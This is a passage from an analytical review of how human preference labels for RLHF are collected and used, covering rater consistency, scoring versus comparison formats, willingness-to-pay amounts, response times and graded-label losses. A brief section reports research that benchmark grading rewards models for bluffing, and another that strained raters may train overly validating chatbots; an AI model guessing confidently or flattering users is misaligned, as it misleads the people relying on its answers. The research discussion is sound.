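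This may partly explain why raters with high ratios gave lower harm scores (the correlation was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues think inconsistency biases judgements towards permissiveness, but the correlation fits equally well with a measure that counts distinctions within a theme as inconsistency. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't remove a particular demographic group. But it does disproportionately remove people with permissive views.

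A filter based on repeated items would avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Even 20 repeats are too few to measure one rater's consistency well, because a rater who repeats her choices 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. Repeats are more useful for judging a whole dataset. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether either kind of filtering produces better reward models.

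### When scores and comparisons conflict

In an earlier experiment, Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) tested whether the form of the question matters. They paid 13 people to score single responses from 1 to 7 and 13 others to compare the same responses in pairs, with a tie option. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. On 59.4% of 500 pairs, the preference implied by the scores differed from the result of the comparison.

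Most of these conflicts were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (about 45% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or roughly a third of those where both produced a winner. Still, the agreement was weak. The formats matched on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and winners.

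The weak agreement may have had more to do with the raters than with the format. The two formats agreed 63.1% of the time, counting a tie in one and a winner in the other as half a match. By the same measure, one person's comparisons agreed with the combined comparisons of three others 62.7% of the time, with no change of format. Combined labels should agree better than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect. But because different people used each format, the experiment can't show that anyone's preference changed.

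The researchers also gave both tasks to GPT-3.5, so differences between people could not explain any conflict between the results. Its scores and comparisons conflicted on 58% of pairs, with opposite winners on 9%. In the comparisons, the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the responses in swapped positions. The model's choice changed with the order on 47% of pairs, which the researchers recorded as ties.

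The raters' explanations suggest how the format of the rating task could matter. One prompt called for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second. One said it made more sense, and the other said it worked as a riddle while the first was "kind of boring". Three other people scored the second response alone and gave it 1 or 2, mostly because it broke the rules on length and format. The first response got 4 or 5. Liveliness is easy to notice when two responses are side by side, but someone scoring a single response has mainly the instructions to judge it against.

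To see whether this affected training, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored each response separately, the gains over plain Alpaca were 5.0 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained model, a difference too small to mean much on 553 prompts. The human judgments therefore show an advantage for training on comparisons only when people compared responses directly.

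With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, the score-trained model won by 5.7 points when the judge gave scores and lost by 3.4 when it made comparisons. A developer who collects comparisons and then evaluates with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

HelpSteer2's raters later showed preferences between responses they had scored equally, which suggests that many of the ties in the 2023 experiment arose only because the scale was too coarse to register small differences. But those raters scored the responses just before comparing them, so they could keep their scores and preferences consistent. This makes the dataset a weak test of whether format can reverse a preference.

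### Raters under strain

The preference may depend on the rater's condition as well as the question. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label under sustained stress start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Given two replies to a grieving user, a stressed rater might choose the one that dwells on the user's feelings over the one that moves on to practical help.

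If strained raters produce a fraction $f$ of the labels and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall chance of choosing it rises by $f\delta$. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, the chance for an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12 instead of 0. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

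Training can enlarge this effect. Developers usually penalise the AI system for moving too far from its starting point. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty, training that reaches the optimum multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the alternative by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is about 3.3 at $\lambda = 0.1$. All these inputs are illustrative, since the paper contains no measurements of $f$ or $\delta$.

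The evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from content moderators, who often work long hours on violent or abusive material with little support. There is much less public evidence about people who compare AI responses, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list signs to look for. A rater's preference for validating replies should grow with her exposure to distressing material. Labels should drift during a session, and raters who share working conditions should shift together. If labels stay stable once researchers account for the topic, the model version and the guideline, the hypothesis loses support.

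They also predict that the trained systems will be unusually validating on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on factual questions. This is weaker evidence, because a company might make its chatbot comforting on purpose.

The paper reports no test of the hypothesis. Its planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, on 200 prompts. The pilot would show whether the proposed measures of comforting language are reliable, but it couldn't show that strain caused anything. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu's training. A direct test needs labels with timestamps and rater identities. For example, a developer could give raters the same neutral and emotional pairs at the start and end of a shift, and randomly vary how much distressing material they see in between. This experiment would need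 ethical review.

### A stable preference, badly measured

Defenders of stable preferences can accept nearly all of these findings. If a rater chooses the warm note in 75% of contexts, these defenders can say that she has a weak preference for it and that each label is a noisy measurement of that preference. This is Thurstone's view, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it often suits constructed preferences. They object that it doesn't account for raters who have no preference, or for answers that depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

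The first case may be less harmful than it sounds. If raters have no opinion about two greetings and choose at random, their labels will split evenly and the reward model will learn a difference of about 0 between the greetings, which seems right. The harm comes when raters without an opinion fall back on the same habit, such as choosing the longer response. Defenders would call that a bias and try to cancel or model it, as developers do when they randomise the order of the responses.

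Repeated labels can help separate the accounts, but not on a single pair under fixed conditions, because a rater with no preference and a rater who values both notes exactly equally will each repeat a forced choice about half the time. A better test would change the wording or order between repeats and average many answers under each condition. The averages should agree if a stable preference lies behind the noise, but keep differing, however many answers the developer collects, if the task produces the preference. In PluriHarms, the results for the two app requests fit a stable preference, while those for the two reactor requests fit a preference produced by the task. However, these are averages over a group, and the reactor difference may reflect misunderstanding.

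The same idea works across formats. Researchers could have the same people score and compare the same responses some weeks apart, and do each task twice. From both tasks they would get a preference for each pair, and a standard correction for measurement error then gives

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{r_{\text{between formats}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{scores repeated}} \times r_{\text{comparisons repeated}}}}$$

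If each format correlates with its own repeat at 0.6 and the two formats also correlate with each other at 0.6, the corrected correlation is 1, and noise alone explains the disagreement. If the formats correlate with each other at only 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.5, so they measure substantially different things.

If noise causes the conflicts between formats, they should occur mainly when the responses are close in quality. Bansal and colleagues found some support for this, since the average gap in human scores was 1.28 points where the formats produced opposite winners and 1.58 where they agreed. Reversals should also be predictable if the rating task produces the preference, with lively responses winning comparisons and obedient ones getting better scores. The fill-in-the-blank example fits this prediction, but one example can't establish a pattern.

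Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the labels mean what the developer thinks. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat her answers reliably, and so will one who takes it to mean "comforting". Developers would have to ask raters how they understood the question.

If scores and comparisons turn out to measure different preferences, neither is automatically the true one, so the developer would have to choose the format closest to how people will use the system. A chatbot user normally reads one answer, which resembles scoring, while a user choosing between two drafts is comparing. Asking raters to state an amount is a third format, and its answers might not match either of the others.

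## The view that raters should report amounts instead of categories

On the cardinal view, a developer should ask raters how much better one response is than another, in a unit such as dollars. Training an AI system often improves its answers to some prompts at the expense of others. Ordinal comparisons, which record only which response won, don't show which of these trade-offs are worth making. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best AI system from such comparisons alone.

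### Equal wins, unequal value

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models that differ on only two prompts. When a user asks for the safe dose of a painkiller, model A gives the right dose and model B gives a dangerous one. When a user asks for a thank-you note, B's note is slightly more graceful. The developer values A's lead on the first prompt at 10 and B's lead on the second at 0.2, so A is better overall by 9.8, but the comparison data record only one win for each model.

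A second developer makes a greeting-card app, and her users almost never ask about medicine. She agrees about which answer to each prompt is better, but A's lead is worth only 0.2 to her and B's is worth 10. Her raters would produce the same labels as the first developer's. A training method that uses only those labels must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. Economists call this an identification problem, because two different preferences produce the same data and collecting more can't distinguish them.

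Whitfill and Slocum's proof is a general form of this argument. They assume that the developer can rank any two models, that her rankings are transitive and continuous, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which she prefers. Her preferences then amount to maximising

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that model $\pi$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is what that answer is worth to her. The data consist of any number of records, each with a prompt, two responses and the better of the two. Training can reach only some set of feasible models. The theorem is that no method picks the developer's favourite feasible model for every feasible set and every preference she might have.

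The word "every" makes this result weaker than it may sound. In the example, tossing a coin would find the right model half the time, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss when a method fails. The theorem also depends on a trade-off. If training could produce a model with A's dose and B's note, comparisons would be enough to identify it as the best. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but from start to finish it rose on 27% of the examples. Some of those increases may reflect overfitting or bad labels instead of a real conflict between prompts.

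*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) models an AI system that has already learned a set of strategies and whose further training only decides which strategy handles which query. There are far more possible queries than strategies. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, any training method can, in the worst case, produce a system whose value falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The lower bound on this factor is therefore ten times larger with 10,000 strategies than with 100.

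### Which labels the theorem covers

The theorem covers forced choices and rankings of several responses to one prompt, since the two developers in the example would rank every set of responses identically. It therefore applies to standard RLHF and DPO, as long as the same pair always gets the same label.

Graded labels solve the example. The first developer's raters would call the right dose "much better" and the graceful note "slightly better", and the second developer's raters would do the reverse. But a single label can still cover leads of very different sizes. If "much better" covers everything above 1.5, then a lead of 2 for A on one prompt and 10 for B on the other gets the same labels as a lead of 10 for A and 2 for B. So no finite set of labels can guarantee the best choice. Graded labels do avoid many of the mistakes that forced choices allow, but only if raters mean the same thing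 by "slightly better" when they judge doses as when they judge notes.

For the theorem not to apply, the data must include some comparison between improvements on different prompts, but the comparison doesn't have to be numerical. A rater could say that the correct dose matters more than the graceful note without stating any amount. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences is enough to fix the values themselves up to the choice of zero and unit. The theorem doesn't apply to such a ranking, even though the ranking is ordinal.

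The theorem assumes that a pair always gets the same label, so it doesn't cover observed choice frequencies either. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person compared every pair many times and her errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, the frequencies would reveal her values. Whitfill and Slocum reply that errors don't measure importance. People would almost always choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over advice they knew to be dangerous, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat these as equally large improvements.

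I find no way around that example if the frequencies are all one has.

Zhao and colleagues add that the developer would need to know the exact relationship between errors and strength. They prove that if the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two responses' values rather than their difference, the worst-case failure returns even though the errors carry information. Most datasets also contain each pair only once, so the developer can't observe how often one response beats the other.

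### How the menu changes what training rewards

Zhao and colleagues show how counting wins can favour the wrong strategy. In one version of their example, a system has three strategies, can't tell three kinds of question apart, and must use the same strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | Value on question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
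| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

RLHF trains the model to use the direct strategy because it wins the most comparisons. The cautious strategy is worth more in total, but it never gives the best answer to any question.

They suggest that this happens to backtracking, the habit of stopping to recheck earlier steps. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they asked the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose, as a rater would, between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the one without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Each choice is sensible because the rechecking was unnecessary, but training on them would discourage a habit that prevents errors elsewhere. Human raters might choose the answer with backtracking more often than Gemini did.

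*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect in benchmarks. Most benchmark graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". Even a one-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for such benchmarks teach their models to bluff.

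Their argument concerns benchmark graders, not raters who compare responses, but the same arithmetic applies to a label menu. Suppose a wrong dose does five times as much harm as a right dose does good. Raters always prefer the right dose to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to the wrong dose. Because they are equally reliable in both comparisons, a reward model trained on forced choices could learn two differences of the same size, set here to 1:

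| What the grader or rater reports | Right dose | "I don't know" | Wrong dose | Expected reward for a guess that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Which response is better | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| How much better it is | 1 | 0 | −5 | −1.4 |

When raters grade answers as right or wrong, a system always benefits from guessing. When raters make forced choices, it benefits if it is more than 50% sure, and when they report amounts, only if it is more than 83% sure.

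### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts using willingness to pay, a method from economics. Raters put the better response on top and typed the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. The payments were hypothetical. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For some pairs, they measured the difference in units of a reference improvement's value instead of dollars.

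A reward model can then learn from the amount $w$ by minimising

$$\big(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w\big)^2$$

If the rater types 5, the loss is zero when the reward difference is 5. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this approach always finds the feasible model the developer most prefers. They assume that the amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much she already has.

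In the example with a high amount, a rater reported 6.34 for an explanation of data structures over a response that consisted of "#NAME?". That is a spreadsheet error message, so the amount probably reflects a damaged file. In the example with a low amount, a rater reported 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

The researchers tested the amounts with a version of DPO that fits them directly. In the first experiment, two models differed on three prompts, so a rater could judge both the individual answers and the models as a whole. Training on amounts favoured the model the rater preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, amounts were right in 44 and DPO in 16. This implies that both counted as right in 12, presumably because the rater liked the models equally. Excluding those 12, amounts were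 right in 32 cases and DPO in 4.

This is the best evidence in the paper, but it has two weaknesses. A rater who has just typed three amounts may add them up when she judges the models, which would make the amounts look more accurate than they are. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

In the second experiment, an existing reward model was used in place of human raters. Training on its exact reward differences produced outputs with 50% higher average reward than training on its forced choices, and reached a higher reward in 2,000 steps than DPO did in 14,000. The same reward model supplied error-free amounts and scored the results, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for human raters.

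Only the third experiment used the human amounts to train a full chatbot:

| Test | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

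The results fit the theory's prediction of gains on important pairs and losses on style. But both models score close to chance on the first test, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. When this constraint was much weaker, the scores on the first test were 50% and 65%, and when it was stronger, both were 34%.

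### Adding up different people's numbers

Raters use numbers differently, and a slider from 0 to 100 doesn't solve this, because a 40 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as a 20. Whitfill and Slocum reply that money is a familiar scale on which $5 really is five times $1. A rater who exaggerates every amount by the same factor does no harm, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best, but exaggerating only the amounts for medical questions would.

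The researchers divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation to put the raters on a common scale. This can erase the differences in importance that the amounts were meant to capture. Suppose the standard deviation is $20 for a rater who judges medical answers and $2 for one who judges thank-you notes. After the division, a typical improvement to a medical answer counts as much as a typical improvement to a note. Giving every rater a random mix of prompts would avoid this.

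Language models used in place of human raters also have trouble with amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports an audit of six models in three domains. Different types of question about the same items implied different monetary values, and the disagreement persisted across the models.

Another objection is that amounts are harder to give. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) repeats the usual view that comparing two items is simpler and more reliable than rating one on an absolute scale. Asking for willingness to pay partly answers this objection, because the rater still compares two responses before she types a number. Whitfill and Slocum's raters estimated that giving amounts added 6–10% to the time per pair, so a fixed budget would buy roughly 6–9% fewer pairs. A developer may not need an amount for every pair. Zhao and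 colleagues cite a voting method that avoids the worst losses, and the number of amounts it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Those amounts could be as simple as flags on especially bad responses.

The hardest objection to answer concerns comparisons between people. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is about one developer's preferences, so it doesn't address how to combine the preferences of different users. Forced choices combine them badly. If 70% of users prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4, B is better on average by 0.5, yet under the Bradley–Terry model A wins 52% of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies a single comparison, every method can suffer some loss of this kind in the worst case.

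Amounts would give the right answer here only if one unit meant the same to everyone. A rich user may offer $20 for an improvement that matters less to her than a $2 improvement matters to a poor user. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation instead assumes that everyone cares equally about the responses overall. Counting votes assumes that a mild preference should have the same weight as a strong one. Data can't show which of these rules is fair, so the developer has to choose one on ethical grounds.

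### Response times as a substitute

A developer could also try to infer strength from how quickly a rater chooses. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. A larger difference makes the evidence build faster. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version in which the chance of choosing A and the average decision time are

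$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{\tanh(d)}{d}$$

where $d$ is the reward difference. The 2 only changes the unit of reward. At a difference of 3, the rater chooses A 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. At a difference of 6, she chooses A more than 99.999% of the time and takes 0.17. Her choices would hardly distinguish the two cases, but her average time halves.

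Two papers extend the theory to raters with different values. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that forced choices alone can't always let a reward model adapt to a new type of rater, and that adding response times removes this limitation. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to use response times to recover the average preference of anonymous raters, which can't always be recovered from choices alone. It also notes that the standard datasets don't yet record response times.

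The evidence from real raters is much less encouraging. Sawarni and colleagues found large gains, but they simulated the response times, even in their test on a real set of images. Kaufmann and colleagues used recorded times from MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four judgements per pair. Their method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference appears to be and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. On simulated data, it matched ordinary training with 61–83% as many comparisons. On MultiPref, ranking by response time worked poorly, but ranking by agreement among the four raters raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer set of test comparisons, by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were uninformative because raters also had to record how strong their preference was, judge several separate qualities and give their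 reasons.

Response times from a simpler task might be less noisy, but they still wouldn't measure importance. A rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second and may need several minutes to check a dose. If faster choices were taken as stronger preferences, the spelling mistake would seem to matter more. Response times might help a developer tell close calls from easy ones among similar prompts, but to weigh an improvement to a dose against an improvement to a thank-you note, the developer would still have to ask what each is worth.

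## Whether finer scales train better reward models

Few developers ask raters for amounts, but many collect graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to discard how strong the preference was and keep only which response the rater preferred. No method of using the strength has become standard, according to the same textbook.

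Whether this wastes anything depends on whether a longer menu gets more information from raters and whether the loss uses that information. Most experiments with human labels compare several losses on labels from one menu, so they are better evidence about losses than about scales.

### Losses for graded labels

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores thank-you note A 0.5 higher than note B, and the rater labels A "slightly better". With $d = r_A - r_B$, the plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$, or 0.47. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes $d$ upwards. Here that strength is $1 - \sigma(d) = 0.38$, and it would be the same if the rater had chosen "much better".

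The loss in *Llama 2* subtracts a margin $m$ that depends on the label:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

In the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta's engineers tried, $m$ is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better". With the "slightly better" label, $d - m$ for the notes is −0.5, so the loss rises to 0.97 and the push to 0.62. With "significantly better", the push would be 0.92. If raters score each response separately instead, the developer can use the difference between the scores as the margin, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

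Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for HelpSteer2, which puts the strength outside the logarithm:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

Here $m$ is 1, 2 or 3. The notes get the same weight as under the plain loss, and a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared in the data three times. The weights also change the result when raters disagree. If half of them say "A is much better" and half say "B is slightly better", the plain loss is lowest at a difference of 0, and the scaled loss is lowest at 1.1, which corresponds to predicted odds of three to one in favor of A.

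A soft label replaces the strength with a probability $p$:

$$L = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values of $p$ for four strengths of preference. With $p = 0.75$ for "slightly better", the loss on the notes is 0.60 and the push is $p - \sigma(d) = 0.13$. The push falls to zero when the rewards differ by about 1.1, because $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$. If they differ by more than that, training reduces the difference.

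Learned thresholds use the ordered logit model from the threshold view. If the label's interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - d)\big]$$

With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the model gives "slightly better" a probability of 23%, so the loss is 1.47. The push on the score difference is 0.23 and falls to zero when the difference reaches 1.0, the middle of the interval. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores.

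This table compares the push on the reward difference under each loss. A negative number means that training reduces the difference:

| Loss | "Slightly better", difference 0.5 | "Much better", difference 0.5 | "Slightly better", difference 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Scaled | 0.38 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Learned thresholds | 0.23 | 0.73 | −0.74 |

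The last column shows a difference between the losses that ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Under the margin and scaled losses, the reward difference for a "slightly better" pair can grow to 3 or 30 without penalty, because the strength rating affects only how strongly training pushes the two rewards apart. Soft labels and learned thresholds penalise a reward difference that is too large for a slight preference. They are therefore better choices for a developer who wants the size of reward differences to reflect the strength raters reported, even if all five losses rank responses equally well.

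Early results with margins were mixed. In *Llama 2*, the margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly separated pairs, and a larger margin helped those pairs more. It also pushed scores towards two extremes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes margins based on calculated preference strength instead of raters' own grades. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, these margins alone brought only minor gains but worked much better with soft labels, which slowed overfitting. Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3.

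### Labels that are right on average

Liu and colleagues offer a principled way to choose the numbers in soft labels. They give each label a value between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "tie" and 1 for "better". They require only that, for every pair of responses, the average label value equal the share of the population that prefers the first response.

Suppose that share is 0.8. In a forced choice, raters meet the condition by saying "better" 80% of the time and "worse" 20% of the time. With a tie option, they can meet it by saying "better" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. If there is also a "slightly better" option worth 0.8, every rater can choose that. The average label is 0.8 in all three cases, but the standard deviation falls from 0.40 to 0.24 and then to 0.

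The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label's value, so with unlimited data only the average label matters, and all three menus would train the same reward model. For Liu and colleagues, a finer menu helps by reducing noise when data are limited. The threshold view makes a stronger claim for graded labels, that they can separate cases that look identical in any number of forced choices.

Their main theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random plus and minus signs. A lower value means the models are less able to memorise noise, and it gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new pairs. According to the theorem, finer labels have a complexity no higher than coarser ones if a developer can turn the finer labels into the coarser ones by adding randomness that leaves the average unchanged. For example, she could replace each "slightly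 better" worth 0.8 with "better" 80% of the time and "worse" otherwise. Any menu that meets the condition can be reduced to forced choices in this way, so no such menu has a higher complexity than a forced choice.

"No higher" allows for no improvement. If raters use only the two end labels, as most did in the IntelliAsk pilot, the labels in between add nothing. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that five labels are better than three. On an evenly divided pair, raters with three labels might all choose "tie", while raters with five might split between the two extremes and still meet the condition.

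### An experiment with simulated raters

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues took 77,016 pairs from a public preference dataset and scored them with a reward model of 27 billion parameters. They divided each difference in score by 6.67 and applied the logistic function to get the "true" share of people preferring the first response. They then drew labels at random so that the labels met the condition, using either two, three or five levels, and trained two small language models as reward models. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

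| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact share | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues claim better learning on both kinds of test. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, however, going from two levels to five adds at most 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The gain on RewardBench is clear, but nearly all of it comes from adding the third level. Going from three levels to five adds 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

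The size of the gain also depends on the loss. When Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two responses' scores once it is large enough, RewardBench accuracy rose only slightly, from 75.8% with forced choices to 76.6% with five levels.

The simulation also favours finer menus because adding a third level removes every label that contradicts the large reward model's ranking. For a pair where 65% of people would prefer A, which is typical after the division by 6.67, the forced choice goes to B 35% of the time. The three-level label is "tie" 70% of the time and "A is better" 30% of the time, and never favours B.

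Real raters with graded menus do disagree about which response is better, as the HelpSteer2 pairs with a merged score of 0 show. The gain of about 3.5 points from the third level is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Still, Liu and colleagues chose to divide by 6.67 partly because many pairs in two real datasets, including HelpSteer2, show only weak preferences.

### Whether real raters meet the condition

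Raters would break the condition if they used "slightly better" in its ordinary sense. Suppose 99% of people prefer a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, but everyone thinks the mistake is trivial and so chooses "slightly better" or "slightly worse". If those labels are worth 0.75 and 0.25, they average 0.745 instead of 0.99. A reward model trained on them would learn a reward difference of 1.1 instead of 4.6.

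On the cardinal view, that error is an improvement. Before assigning numbers to the labels, developers should decide whether rewards should reflect how many people agree or how much the difference matters.

The condition also fails, though less severely, if raters behave as the threshold view describes. At a reward difference of 1.0, 73% of raters would choose A in a forced choice. If raters instead use five labels with evenly spaced values and thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the labels average 0.69. For the stricter group, with thresholds at ±1.5 and ±3.0, the labels average only 0.60, and the reward model would learn a difference of 0.4 instead of 1.0.

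Liu and colleagues defend the condition with Francis Galton's report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But everyone in the competition was guessing the same physical quantity, whereas a rater asked how much better a response is isn't guessing what share of people would prefer it. Liu and colleagues' proposed guideline, which defines "slightly better" as preferred by 75% of people, would make the rater's task more like the competition. Even then, raters' errors would cancel out only if they don't share a bias, such as overestimating how many people have their tastes.

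Developers could check the condition by having one large group of raters make forced choices and another use the graded menu on the same pairs. If the condition holds, the average label value should match the share of forced choices on each pair, apart from sampling error.

### Learned thresholds on human labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their losses on labels from actual raters. They trained reward models from three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared learned thresholds with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The next table shows accuracy in per cent for symmetric learned thresholds and for the best of the three other losses in each case. RM-Bench is a second set of test comparisons, designed around subtle differences and style.

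| Dataset and base model | RewardBench, thresholds | RewardBench, best rival | RM-Bench, thresholds | RM-Bench, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) |
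| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

Learned thresholds score highest in seven of the twelve comparisons. This is a strict standard, because it compares them with the best alternative each time, and a developer can't know in advance which alternative that will be. Averaged over the six rows, thresholds score 78.5 on RewardBench, against 76.8 for the scaled loss, 75.4 for the margin and 73.8 for soft labels. On RM-Bench they average 63.8, and the margin is second with 62.8.

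These leads are small compared with the apparent variation between runs. Afsharrad and colleagues used only one random seed, so they couldn't measure that variation directly, but some of their other results suggest it is large. Allowing the thresholds to be asymmetric adds only three parameters to a model with billions, yet it lowered the RewardBench score of Zephyr trained on HelpSteer3 from 76.4 to 68.5. If training were stable, I would expect such a minor change to have a much smaller effect.

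All four methods in the table use the strength of the preference, and none is the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The results therefore compare ways to use graded labels that a developer already has, and can't show whether seven labels are better than two.

### The size of the errors

The paper compares learned thresholds with the plain loss in one place, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the threshold model 282, or 35% fewer. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the threshold model. Afsharrad and colleagues present this 87% fall as evidence of much better calibration.

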